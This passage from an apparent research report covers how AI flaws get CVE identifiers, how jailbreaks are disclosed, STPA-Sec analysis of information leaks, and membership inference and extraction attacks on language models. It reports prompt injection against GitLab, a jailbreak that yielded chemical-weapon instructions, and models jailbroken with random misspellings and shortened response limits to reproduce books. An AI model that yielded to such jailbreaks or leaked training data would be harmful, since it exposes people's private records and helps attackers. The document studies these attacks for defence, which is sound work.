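Minutes of the CVE Board (2025) record that its AI working group had drafted a playbook on when flaws in AI products should get CVE identifiers, and that the group saw most issues as arising in applications of models, not in the models themselves. One entry for an application flaw, reproduced in GCVE's *CWE-1427*, describes how an attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue from GitLab, a platform for managing software projects. The identifier is assigned to GitLab's product, and the entry lists the affected versions so customers know what to update. A page from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response center, lists 29 vulnerabilities under the same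 type of weakness.

The rules that took effect in August 2026 are more permissive than NVIDIA. They forbid the organizations that assign identifiers from deciding solely on the type of technology, naming artificial intelligence as an example. They permit an identifier for a product that someone has made malicious, which fits the backdoor exception. A function that nobody can use securely gets one identifier for all the products that rely on it, which weakens the objection that attacks that work on every model are too general to catalogue. Under the rules, an organization that can't reach a clear decision should err toward assigning an identifier.

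Jailbreaks are less likely to qualify as vulnerabilities under the rules. The ability to bypass an "inherently imperfect" detection technique does not normally count as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. A prompt filter is probably such an imperfect technique, so a single prompt that bypasses it would not receive an identifier, but a method that bypasses it for nearly every harmful request might.

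The developer has considerable influence over all these decisions. The supplier of a product often gets the first chance to assign the identifier, and others should agree if the supplier decides that a vulnerability exists. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* agrees with NVIDIA that attacks such as evasion do not fit the CVE system, but concludes instead that the industry needs to connect existing ways of sharing vulnerability information with newer catalogues of AI risks.

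### Disclosure without identifiers

A researcher can report a flaw privately, and the developer can fix it, whether or not the flaw ever gets an identifier. In coordinated disclosure, as this practice is called in software, the finder gives the developer some time to respond before publishing. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36 percent had no channel for reports and only 18 percent explicitly mentioned AI-related risks.

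*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programs. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that yield help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but participants must sign agreements not to publish without consent. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI a jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon and received only an automated reply.

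Google argues that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines, so a disclosure program is unsuitable. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them, alert every affected developer and allow publication after a limited delay. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute had already supported bounty programs for safeguard bypasses in 2025.

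The difficulty is partly that recipients of reports disagree about what they want to receive. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that some accept only vulnerabilities, some only incidents, and others a mixture. Their own tool, FLARE-AI, accepts all of these and can send one report to several organizations. They use "flaw" as the broadest term, for any conditions or behaviors that allow someone to violate a policy on the system's safety, security or other undesirable effects. People can therefore submit reports without first settling what a vulnerability is.

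The lack of a common scale became a practical problem in June 2026. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* recounts how the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Amazon researchers reportedly got Fable 5 to find software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic suspended access worldwide because it could not verify users' nationality. Anthropic's tests showed that several less capable models could reproduce the results.

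Anthropic then published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The scale scores how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find the jailbreak. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the sum of these scores sets a minimum rating, which assessors can raise if it understates the danger. Ratings also change over time. In Anthropic's example, described by SecurityBrief New Zealand, a model that found the notorious software flaw Log4Shell before its public disclosure would have helped attackers greatly, but finding it now gives them no advantage because ordinary scanners already detect it.

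### What a system-level definition would change

Under STPA-Sec, as for NVIDIA, memorization and jailbreaks would not be system-level vulnerabilities. But NVIDIA's reason, that the model is performing as designed, would not be enough, because a component can perform as designed and still contribute to a loss, as the Mars Polar Lander's computer did. Memorization would stay in the analysis as a possible cause of disclosure, and somebody would have to control it whether or not it had an identifier.

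Who is responsible for preventing a vulnerable state depends on the system boundary. A company that runs a chat service controls the model, the filters and the user accounts, so "the service gives a user working instructions for a chemical weapon" is a state of its own system. The company is also the application developer, so it cannot pass the problem to one. A company that publishes the weights instead gives up control of access and filtering when it releases them. The model is then the whole product, and "the released model contains confidential records that a user can recover" meets all three criteria. Advice to monitor queries does not help this company, which has to deal with the records before it publishes.

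The definition would also change what counts as a fix. A developer that blocks a reported jailbreak has removed one cause, but the service can still produce the instructions in response to another prompt. Resilient Cyber reports that Apostol Vassilev of NIST proved in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Designers therefore can't enforce a constraint that no prompt may ever get past the filters, just as they can't enforce one that no input may ever fool a vision model. They have to look for constraints that other parts of the system can enforce, for instance by denying the model access to equipment or data it doesn't need.

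Severity would depend more on the deployment in an STPA-Sec analysis than in Anthropic's draft. The draft rates the jailbreak technique, whereas an STPA-Sec analysis would rank it by the losses it could cause in a particular system. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak poses very different risks in a customer-service chatbot and in a model that can operate a company's production systems. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot rank jailbreaks this way alone, because it does not know everywhere customers have deployed the model.

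The best argument for keeping a catalogue of component weaknesses is that many organizations can depend on the same component. A thousand hospitals and banks that use one model would write a thousand different system-level vulnerabilities, and none of them would learn about a newly discovered backdoor from the others' statements. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests that organizations subscribe to reports by tag, so that Meta, for example, would receive any report about its Llama 3.3 model. An analyst could record such tags in the loss scenarios that depend on the model. When a report arrived, a hospital would know which scenarios to reopen and could use them to work out whether its patients were at risk.

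## Whether a method built on control can capture information losses

Analysts can use "The service discloses a confidential record to someone with no right to see it" as a system-level vulnerability, but they then have to find its causes by searching a diagram of commands and feedback. Several researchers doubt this search will find leaks, because a system can carry out every command correctly while an outsider reads the data.

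### The objection and its two parts

Yu et al. argue that STPA-Sec puts too little emphasis on confidentiality. One of their two reasons is that analysts don't examine the channels that carry commands. In a water-cooling system, analysts would ask when it is wrong to give the command "increase the water flow", but not who else can read the link that delivers it.

The other reason is that data with no role in control never appears in the diagram. When an external device updates a car's software, the diagram shows a request and a response. Analysts can ask whether the car might accept an illegal request or drop a valid response, but nothing in the diagram represents somebody listening in.

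Yu et al. recount a similar complaint from Schmittner, Ma and Puschner, who wrote in 2016 that STPA-Sec leaves out data exchanges not directly connected to control and cannot cover properties such as confidentiality. Torkildson, Li and Johnsen (2019) came to much the same view in *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA* after analyzing an autonomous boat.

STPA-Sec can express an information loss, contrary to the objection's first claim, since Leveson and Thomas include "loss of sensitive information" among their sample losses. The second claim, that the later steps are bad at finding the causes of such a loss, is more plausible, and their handbook gives some reason to suspect it. The handbook traces each of its eight sample hazards to the losses it could cause, and loss of sensitive information is the only one of the eight sample losses that no hazard leads to.

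Leveson and Thomas partly answer the complaint about channels. They deliberately leave the physical medium out of the control diagram and return to it in the fourth step, where analysts ask whether an adversary could intercept or learn a signal. But that step starts from either an insecure command or a correct command that the system executes badly. If somebody listens in while the system properly executes a correct command, the analysts may have no scenario in which to ask that question.

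### An autonomous boat

Two small studies bear on whether analysts miss leaks in practice. Torkildson and colleagues analyzed Revolt, a three-meter scale model of a concept ship. They listed six losses, including "loss of information", and examined the commands that control the boat's position, speed, course and system access. A typical finding was that a speed command from shore could arrive too late because someone had jammed the Wi-Fi.

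They then added other security techniques to see what STPA-Sec had missed. A data-flow diagram, which shows how data moves between parts of a system, exposed five more threats, mostly missing encryption between components. Misuse cases, which describe how someone might abuse each function, added two. An attack tree added one, and a model of the boat's operating process added another, in which a malicious operator installs a keylogger to steal information about the cargo and the boat's movements. A fifth technique, which maps social dependencies, found no new threats.

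The study supports the second claim because the list of losses included information from the start, and the analysts still overlooked ways to lose it. Some of the extra threats may have been found only because the same boat was examined a second time, but that would not explain why the data-flow diagram did better than the other techniques. Missing encryption can also expose commands to tampering, which STPA-Sec should catch anyway.

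The fault may lie more with the prompts than with the method. Torkildson and colleagues searched for causes using guide words that Schmittner and colleagues had added to the control loop. *A Novel System-Theoretic Matrix-Based Approach to Analysing Safety and Security* (Liew, Sabaliauskaite and colleagues, 2021) reproduces the resulting diagram. Its security prompts, which include tampered feedback, replaced sensors and jammed inputs, all concern altering, faking or blocking something, and none covers an outsider reading a signal. Repeating the boat study with Leveson and Thomas's later prompts, which mention interception, would be a fairer test.

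### A digital car key

Yu et al. compared STPA-Sec with their own data-flow variant, STPA-DFSec. Their example is a system that lets people lock and unlock a car from a smartphone over Bluetooth, after registering the phone with a cloud server. They considered only deliberate attacks.

Both analyses start from the same two losses: physical property, meaning the car and its contents, and non-physical property, such as the manufacturer's reputation and intellectual property. They also share three vulnerabilities:

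- Invalid users can control the doors without valid users noticing.
- Valid users cannot control the doors.
- Sensitive information leaks, such as personal data or the communication protocol.

The list of losses does not mention the driver's privacy, so leaked personal data seems to matter mainly through the manufacturer's reputation.

The analyses diverge at the second step. The STPA-Sec diagram shows control actions, such as "smartphone registers at the server", in which the phone sends an account name, a password and its public key. The STPA-DFSec diagram shows functions that process data, such as "encrypt data by the server's public key", and arrows for the data passing between them. For each function, analysts ask what happens if it does not run, if it runs, or if it runs past its time limit.

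Yu et al. found four kinds of insecure behavior in the encryption function. The phone might skip encryption but report success, use a forged key, use a malicious algorithm, or take too long. Any of the first three could leak information or let a stranger control the doors, and the delay could stop a valid user from controlling them.

But the STPA-Sec analysis also includes an insecure control action in which registration succeeds but the account name and password leak. Yu et al. list three possible causes: the phone does not protect the data, the server does not protect it, or an attacker eavesdrops on the path and decrypts it. The last is the kind of illegal monitoring that they said earlier in the paper STPA-Sec could not identify directly.

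This undermines the strong form of the objection, but it doesn't show that the guide words led the analysts to the leak. Leveson and Thomas require each entry to give the context that makes a command unsafe and reject entries that give only the result, such as "provides Brake command resulting in a collision". "Registers, but the password leaks" also gives only the result. A correct entry would be "the phone sends the password while an outsider can read the connection". To write that, analysts must already be thinking about eavesdroppers, as Yu et al. presumably were after listing leaks as a vulnerability.

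Yu et al. then matched the scenarios from the two analyses. The STPA-Sec scenario "smartphone's software is modified maliciously" corresponds to three scenarios in the data-flow variant: skipped encryption, a replaced key and an altered algorithm. One scenario in the variant can also correspond to several in STPA-Sec, because registering, logging in and locking the door all use the same encryption and transmission functions. The variant therefore locates a fault more precisely, while STPA-Sec identifies which service it affects.

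None of the published examples is a leak that the variant found and STPA-Sec missed. Yu et al. developed the variant and carried out both analyses themselves, on a system they call a toy example. They present the variant as a complement to STPA-Sec and propose experiments with different groups of analysts, which would provide better evidence.

### Proposed repairs

Other researchers have tried to fix STPA-Sec without waiting for such experiments. *STPA-SafeSec* (Friedberg, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2017) combines the safety and security versions of the method and applies the result to a power grid. It adds a second diagram for the physical parts of each control loop, including network devices and connections. Analysts then mark which constraints an attack on each part could violate, and study the most critical parts in depth.

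The second diagram addresses the complaint about channels but not confidentiality. Liew and colleagues point out that STPA-SafeSec covers only threats to availability and integrity. This is understandable, since Friedberg and colleagues wanted to show how security flaws affect physical safety. Liew and colleagues' method uses STRIDE, a Microsoft checklist of threats that includes information disclosure.

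Shapiro's STPA-Priv goes further toward covering information losses. Snyder (2016), in *Privacy Risk Analysis Based on System Control Structures*, explains that it replaces "losses" with "adverse consequences" and requires analysts to derive these from a privacy framework they choose. It also accepts open-loop controls, which return no feedback to whoever applies them. A privacy policy is one example, because the company may never find out whether anyone read it.

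Shapiro's example is a smart television that recognizes what is on the screen and reports it to the manufacturer, which passes aggregate data to analytics companies. The analysis identified ten erroneous control actions, including "Micro-level data can be inferred from aggregate data", meaning that an analytics company could work out the viewing habits on a particular television.

This entry is a useful precedent for machine learning because membership inference also works back from something made from many records to a single one. Like the car-key entry, however, it describes a result rather than a command. The command is presumably the manufacturer's release of figures that it has not combined well enough to hide one household.

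In *Exploratory Study of the Privacy Extension for System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA-Priv)*, an outside group (Mindermann, Riedel and colleagues, 2017) tried STPA-Priv on a smartphone game for children with diabetes. Players enter their blood sugar values, and the game records where and when they do so. Physicians, parents and urban planners each receive some of the data. The group found that a high score could let other players estimate a child's health without seeing any blood sugar values. Patterns in the data sent to urban planners could also identify a player.

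These are leaks by inference. The analysts found them in the first step with help from LINDDUN, a catalogue of privacy threats such as linkability and identifiability. Mindermann and colleagues conclude that STPA-Priv needs at least a threat catalogue to be useful. They did not compare their results with another method's, so it is unclear how much STPA-Priv contributed beyond the catalogue.

The catalogue helps analysts remember what can happen to people's data without having to guess who will attack or how. Using a catalogue still doesn't fit well with a method that tries to put off thinking about threats, but it seems a reasonable compromise for finding leaks that the standard guide words don't suggest.

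The data-flow variant has a different advantage for an ML-enabled system, because its diagram would naturally trace the training records through the weights to the answers. The control diagram in the drone exercise left out the training data. But analysts using the data-flow variant need to know how the system processes data, which may still be undecided early in a design.

### An answer as an insecure control action

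Ordinary STPA is enough to capture a leak in a single answer. Schulker (2024) applied it at the Software Engineering Institute to a planning assistant for military staff, in *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems*. The assistant would answer questions about planning orders, which can run to more than 100 pages. One model converts text into numerical vectors, a retrieval component finds relevant records, and a language model writes the answer.

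The analysis lists 17 unsafe control actions. Most concern missing, late or wrong output, but two concern disclosure: the language model provides information it is not intended to share, and the system gives access to unauthorized people. The first still needs a context, because "not intended to share" does not specify what the model may share or with whom. A fuller version might be that the model quotes an order to an officer who is not cleared for that operation.

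Schulker also compared the 17 entries with the measures available for language models, and concluded in January 2024 that the research literature did not help measure information-security risks. A team could therefore write the constraint on disclosure but have no good way to test whether its design met it.

Whether analysts draw an answer as a control action or as feedback may affect whether they find a leak. Leveson and Thomas advise that confusing the two usually does little harm, because analysts who miss a problem among the control actions will find it when they look for bad feedback. This works for a late or incorrect signal but may not work for a leak, because analysts look for feedback that is missing, delayed or wrong, and an accurate answer that reaches the wrong person is none of these. Drawing every release of information as a control action is safer when confidentiality is at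 stake.

### Many harmless answers

Some leaks come from combining answers that are each acceptable on their own. Suppose a service reports average salaries but never individual ones. On Monday, the average for a team of ten is $50,000. On Tuesday, after one person has left, the average for the remaining nine is $49,000. The total has fallen from $500,000 to $441,000, so anyone with both answers can work out that the person who left earned $59,000.

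An attacker can combine a trained model's answers in a similar way, though each may reveal so little that the attacker needs thousands of them. The table's illustrative entries apply Leveson and Thomas's four guide words to this case and to the publication of a model's weights.

| Guide word | A service answers a query | A company publishes its weights |
|---|---|---|
| Not providing | It refuses only questions about people in its training data, so a refusal reveals who they are | No leak |
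| Providing | It answers when this answer and the earlier ones together exceed the disclosure limit | It publishes a model from which users can recover confidential records |
| Too early, too late or out of order | It answers before counting what its other servers have just released | It publishes before finishing its tests for recoverable records |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Not applicable to a single answer | Not applicable, and withdrawing the file does not remove copies |

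The guide words can express the accumulating leak. The important entry, in the second row, is valid because Leveson and Thomas allow the context to include previous actions. This case therefore does not refute their claim that the four categories are complete.

The guide words are much less help in discovering the leak. An engineer who asks when braking is dangerous will soon think of takeoff, but none of the four categories prompts an analyst to ask what a user has already learned. The entry also singles out the answer that crosses the limit, though that answer may reveal no more than any of the thousand before it.

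Analysts can make the accumulation easier to see by examining the control action "give this account access" instead of "answer a query". Access has a duration, so the fourth guide word applies. The insecure control action is that the service leaves access open after the account has reached its limit. Leveson and Thomas similarly treat braking either as one continuous command or as separate commands to start and stop.

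Another of their prompts is whether a command with an adjustable amount could be excessive. A service that reports a probability to six decimal places when users need only a yes or no may disclose more information than necessary with each response.

In the fourth step, the analysts would ask why the service keeps answering past the limit. Its process model is a tally of what it has released to each user, and the tally will be too low if one person has several accounts. Since the operator cannot observe what users work out from the answers, the disclosure limit is partly an open-loop control of the kind STPA-Priv allows. Designers have to set the limit cautiously because they will not learn from the service itself if it is too high.

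### After the weights are public

Publishing the weights is a single decision, and the guide words work well for it. The analysis becomes difficult afterward because the company no longer controls the published copies. Leveson and Thomas say an analysis needs at least one controller, one control action and one controlled process, but after publication the company has no further control action for analysts to examine.

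Once a model is published, any extraction of records happens outside the system boundary, so only decisions made before publication can prevent the loss. Analysts can include those decisions by extending the control diagram back to training. Leveson and Thomas treat development processes as one way to control a system, so the team that selects training data can appear as a controller. Its command is "include this record", which is insecure when the record is confidential and users could recover it from the published model.

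The usual search for causes then works again. The data team might include the record because it believes the model will stay inside the company, while another department is already planning to publish the model. The team's process model is flawed because it lacks information, as with the brake controller whose process model does not show that the aircraft has landed. The company could prevent this by requiring the data team's approval before anyone publishes the weights.

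## Training-data leakage and membership inference

A data team that approves training records before a company publishes a model's weights needs to know what outsiders could learn from the model. Outsiders might learn that the company trained on a certain record, what the record contains, or something about the whole group it came from. These disclosures can harm different people, so a constraint written to prevent one disclosure may not prevent the others.

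### What a model can reveal

If a clinic for alcohol addiction trains a model on its patients' files and puts the model online, an outsider might work out that the clinic trained it on a particular woman's file, which is membership inference. They might get the model to repeat part of the file, such as what she told her doctor, which is training-data extraction. Or they might learn from the model that people with a certain blood marker tend to relapse.

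Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* that such a pattern, like the link between smoking and lung disease, holds for the whole population, so leaving out the woman's file would not protect her. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) accordingly counts a correct guess about someone's secret as a disclosure only if that person's presence in the data made the guess more accurate. It leaves harm to everyone else for "a broader ethical framework" to address.

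In STPA-Sec, analysts can treat people with the marker as stakeholders and higher insurance premiums as their loss. The analysts will have to identify that loss themselves, because tests for membership or extraction won't detect it.

### Membership inference as a test

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien et al., 2021) defines membership inference as a game. A challenger trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a record from the training data or a new record of the same kind. The attacker queries the model and guesses which kind of record it was given. Most attacks compute a score for the record and guess "member" if the score passes a threshold. The simplest score is the model's error on the record, since training reduces error on the training data.

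The true-positive rate (TPR) of a membership-inference attack is the share of members that it correctly flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. A stricter threshold lowers both.

A harmless membership inference attack and a serious one can have the same average accuracy. Carlini and colleagues imagine one attack that is always right about a known 0.1 percent of users and guesses at random for the rest, and another that is right 50.05 percent of the time for every user. Both average 50.05 percent, but only the first lets an attacker know for sure whether some users' data was in the training set.

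The same thing happens in practice. When Carlini and colleagues attacked an image classifier using the simple error score, the attack was right 60 percent of the time overall. But it was right only 48 percent of the time on the 1 percent of images with the lowest error, which the attack rated most likely to be members. They therefore recommend reporting the TPR at a very low FPR, such as 0.1 percent.

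"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" introduces LiRA (Likelihood Ratio Attack), which accounts for records that are easy for any model, even one that wasn't trained on them. The attacker trains many "shadow models", some with the record and some without, and checks which group the target model resembles more closely on that record. At low false-positive rates, LiRA found about ten times as many members as earlier attacks.

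### Why the number of members matters

A low FPR does not guarantee that most of an attack's positive results are correct. Suppose an attack has a TPR of 5 percent and an FPR of 0.1 percent, and the attacker tries it on 10,000 people.

| | 100 of the 10,000 are members | 5,000 of the 10,000 are members |
|---|---|---|
| Right accusations | 5% of 100 = 5 | 5% of 5,000 = 250 |
| Wrong accusations | 0.1% of 9,900 ≈ 10 | 0.1% of 5,000 = 5 |
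| Share of accusations that are right | About 33% | About 98% |

The two columns differ only in the list of candidates, which the model's operator does not choose. Since STPA-Sec assumes a worst-case environment, the analyst should consider an attacker with a good shortlist, such as a neighbor who has seen several people enter the clinic's building. The attack's poor results when screening a whole town would not protect those people.

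The ten people whom the attacker wrongly identifies as being in the training data may also be harmed. An employer who believes that an applicant attended an addiction clinic may reject the applicant even if the belief is false. An analyst who considers only people in the training data will overlook these ten.

In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and colleagues (2026) tested LiRA on models whose developers had taken standard steps to prevent overfitting, or learning the training records too closely. The attacker could train 256 shadow models but could not use the target's training data to set the threshold for classifying a record as a member. When members made up 10 percent or less of the candidates, the share of records classified as members that were in fact members often fell well below the near-perfect levels of earlier evaluations.

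The records that LiRA flagged at very low false-positive rates also varied greatly between training runs. An operator therefore can't run the attack once, give extra protection to the flagged patients and assume the rest are safe.

### A limit that holds for every attack

When one membership inference attack fails, a better one may still succeed. Differential privacy limits how much any attack can reveal about whether a particular record was in the training data. Developers usually achieve it by capping each record's influence during training and adding random noise.

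Under differential privacy, the probability of any training outcome when a given record is included in the training data is at most e^ε times the probability without it, plus δ. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions.

Now let the outcome be "the attacker flags this record as a member". Its probability is the TPR if the developer used the record and the FPR otherwise. Substituting these gives the bound that *That which we call private* (2019) states for any membership test:

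TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter language model that Google trained with ε of at most 2 and δ of about one in ten billion. Since e² is about 7.39, an attacker who accepts an FPR of 0.1 percent can identify at most 0.74 percent of members. This guarantee rules out the attack in the table, which has a TPR of 5 percent.

If 100 of the 10,000 candidates are members, the attacker could expect to correctly identify fewer than one member and wrongly flag about ten non-members. If 5,000 are members, the limit still allows 37 correct identifications and 5 wrong ones. Differential privacy limits how much the model adds to what the attacker already knew, so an attacker who starts with a list containing many members can still do harm.

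The bound holds however many questions the attacker asks, and even if the attacker has the weights. It therefore avoids a weakness of tallying answers, which fails when one person opens several accounts. Analysts can also use the bound to fill in the "set amount" in a vulnerability statement. If stakeholders decide that no attacker should identify more than 1 percent of patients at an FPR of 0.1 percent, ε must be no more than about 2.3.

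The analyst has to check what counts as one record under the guarantee. For *VaultGemma* it is a sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), and repeated sequences count separately. By the usual worst-case calculation, two copies double ε to 4, which raises the limit on the true-positive rate at an FPR of 0.1 percent from 0.74 to about 5.5 percent. With four copies the formula gives nearly 300 percent, so it no longer limits the rate. Google's training mixture could include the same document up to seven times. A clinic would need to calculate ε for all of a patient's notes together.

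Noise also makes models less useful. Google's model performs about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. In a medical system, lost accuracy can harm patients.

Membership inference can also expose a false claim of differential privacy. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) explains that an attack refutes the claimed ε if its TPR and FPR violate the bound that ε implies. If a developer claims an ε of 2 but an auditor reliably achieves a TPR of 5 percent at an FPR of 0.1 percent, the true ε must be at least 3.9, and a programming error may explain the discrepancy.

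### How well attacks work on language models

Shokri and colleagues carried out the first membership inference attacks on machine-learning models, testing whether they could tell if a given record was in a model's training data. They used commercial services to train models on 10,000 shopping records, then attacked those models. Their median accuracy was 94 percent for Google's service and 74 percent for Amazon's, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For a model trained on Texas hospital discharge records, accuracy was over 70 percent.

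Large language models are a different case because they learn from billions of texts and may see each only once. Some researchers nevertheless reported good results, but their members and non-members often differed in ways other than membership. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after 2023 as non-members. A classifier that used only which words appeared in each article, without consulting the language model, found 94.7 percent of the members at an FPR of 5 percent.

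Wang and colleagues avoided this by comparing texts from before and after a fixed point in a model's shuffled training order. They tried six common attacks on Pythia, a family of open models, at sizes up to 2.8 billion parameters. They mainly measured AUC, the probability that an attack scores a random member above a random non-member. No attack did significantly better than chance, which is an AUC of 0.5.

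Stronger attacks can identify some training data. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models of up to one billion parameters to run LiRA. The AUC stayed below 0.7 under typical training conditions. Of the 1,000 texts that the attack ranked as most likely to be in one model's training data, 713 were members. This is a modest result because about half of all the candidates were members.

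The best-controlled experiment is in Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues' *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026). They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, added one document from each pair to the training data at random, and reran an official training stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open language model. They compared the result with the publicly released model, which had trained on the same data without the added documents. No real attacker would have such a comparison model.

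Even with this advantage, the attack could rarely identify a document that the model had seen once. The AUC was 0.767, but the TPR was 3.8 percent at an FPR of 1 percent and 0.19 percent at an FPR of 0.1 percent. At the 1 percent FPR, 79 percent of the documents flagged as members would be members if half the candidates were, 17 percent if one in 20 were, and 0.8 percent if one in 500 were.

An analyst should not conclude that every record is safe, because the averages conceal some much riskier cases:

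- **Short, formulaic texts.** When Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for each type of document, they identified 52 percent of posts from the question site StackExchange at an FPR of 1 percent. Many hospital records are short and formulaic too, although the study did not include any.
- **Repeated texts.** For scientific papers, the TPR at the same FPR rose from 6 percent after one exposure to 14 percent after two, 41 percent after four and 79 percent after eight. These figures are rough because there were only about 100 pairs at each higher level. A medical note that staff copy forward at every visit might be at similar risk.
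- **Collections.** With 13 matched pairs, a statistical test had an 80 percent chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection. Using an earlier published version of the model as the comparison, which is more realistic, it took 87 pairs.

Small models may also be more exposed, because developers often train them on the same records many times. In one experiment by Hayes and colleagues, training for two passes on half the data instead of one pass on all of it raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. The clinic's model might therefore be easier to attack than a much larger model trained on the web.

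### Extracting long passages

Extracting a text from a model proves that it was in the training data, but an attacker may be able to identify a training text without being able to extract it. Hayes and colleagues checked whether they could extract the 713 texts that LiRA had correctly identified as training data. An attacker would need more than 230,000 attempts to have a 90 percent chance of extracting even the easiest one. A team that tests only for membership therefore can't tell which records a user could recover.

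In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover 13 books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and an instruction to continue exactly, then kept asking for more. The researchers first had to jailbreak two of the models by trying random misspellings of the instruction until one worked. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. The table shows their results for the first Harry Potter novel.

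| Model | Jailbreak | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The table doesn't rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each and reported their best runs. They mostly picked books that another model was known to have memorized, and most experiments still recovered 10 percent or less. As a control, they tried a novel published after all four models' training cutoffs, and the procedure failed at the first step.

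Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes refused when Ahmed and colleagues allowed responses of 1,000 tokens, but not when they reduced the limit to 250. They then assembled nearly the whole novel from 480 requests. This matters for a control analysis because a filter that checks each answer separately can miss such an attack.

Another study reports that models can reproduce most of a book, but its main figures are disputed. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) fine-tuned three commercial models on an author's books and prompted them with plot summaries of other books. By its headline measure, some models reproduced 85 to 90 percent of a book. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that this measure counts matches as short as five words and pools them over 100 attempts at each excerpt, and that the summaries may give away some of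 the text. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* also lacks a control with books the models had never seen. Cooper, who co-wrote the study of 13 books, accepts that the longest matches, of hundreds of words, are genuine.

The usual standard counts a match as extraction only if it is at least 50 tokens long, or about 37 words, so that researchers don't mistake a common phrase for a memorized one. This threshold would be a poor privacy limit, because a patient's name and diagnosis can fit into five words. A model may also disclose a diagnosis in different words from the record. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes that a paraphrase can preserve sensitive information without matching the training text. The constraint for the clinic should therefore cover the facts in a file as well as its wording.

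The book results do not show how easily someone could extract a patient's file. Popular novels probably appear many times in training data, in whole or in quotation, while a patient's file may appear only once. The experiment does show that refusals are weak evidence of safety, because GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter but may have memorized more.

### When membership is a loss

For extraction, the analyst can use the vulnerability already stated, that the service discloses a confidential record to someone with no right to see it. For membership inference, the analyst needs a rule for when revealing membership counts as a vulnerability, because knowing that a developer trained on a record is sometimes harmless.

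A reasonable rule is that membership is a loss when being in the training data reveals something that a person wants to keep secret and the outsider does not already know. Attendance at an addiction clinic is a clear example. Shokri and colleagues observe that a patient's presence in the data for a disease model can reveal that the patient has the disease. Strictly, the listed loss would be "loss of secrecy about attending the clinic". Membership inference would be one possible cause, and a receptionist telling others who attends would be another.

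*Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) questions whether membership matters even here, because the usual tests only show whom a developer selected from some population. If everyone in that population has lung cancer, finding out who was selected reveals nothing about anyone's health. This is a fair criticism of the tests, in which members and non-members come from the same population. But an employer would be comparing job applicants, most of whom don't have lung cancer, so finding out that an applicant was a member would reveal the diagnosis.

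*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) raises a dilemma for membership inference. If the training data cover only part of a population, a person can deny being a member, since the matching record may belong to someone else with the same characteristics. If the data cover the whole population, everyone's membership is already known.

The denial is plausible for a record that contains only an age and a postcode, but less so for a voice recording or a DNA sequence. Even when it is plausible, an employer may not wait for proof. Training data covers everyone only if it includes everyone on the attacker's list of candidates. A clinic can use the files of all its patients and still have treated only a small part of the town.

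In practice, however, the harm is limited because the attacker usually needs a copy of the record, or something close to it, to run the test. Someone who already has a patient's full medical file has little to gain from learning that the clinic used it. Membership inference is most dangerous when only the record's presence in the clinic's data reveals the diagnosis, as may be the case with a photograph or DNA sequence.

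When membership in the training data is not secret, membership inference can be used to measure how strongly individual records influence the model. A high TPR indicates strong influence, so the system may be disclosing more about one person than is permitted. Analysts should then look for causes such as duplicate records or too many passes over the data. A low TPR is weaker evidence, because the attack may only have been poor, and because Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between exposure to membership inference and ease of extraction.

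### Three datasets

The rule gives different results for different collections of data. The entries below are illustrations, not findings from published analyses.

| Training data | A record was used | What a record contains | A trait of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Usually a measurement | A loss if the text is private or copying it harms its owner | Usually what the model is for |
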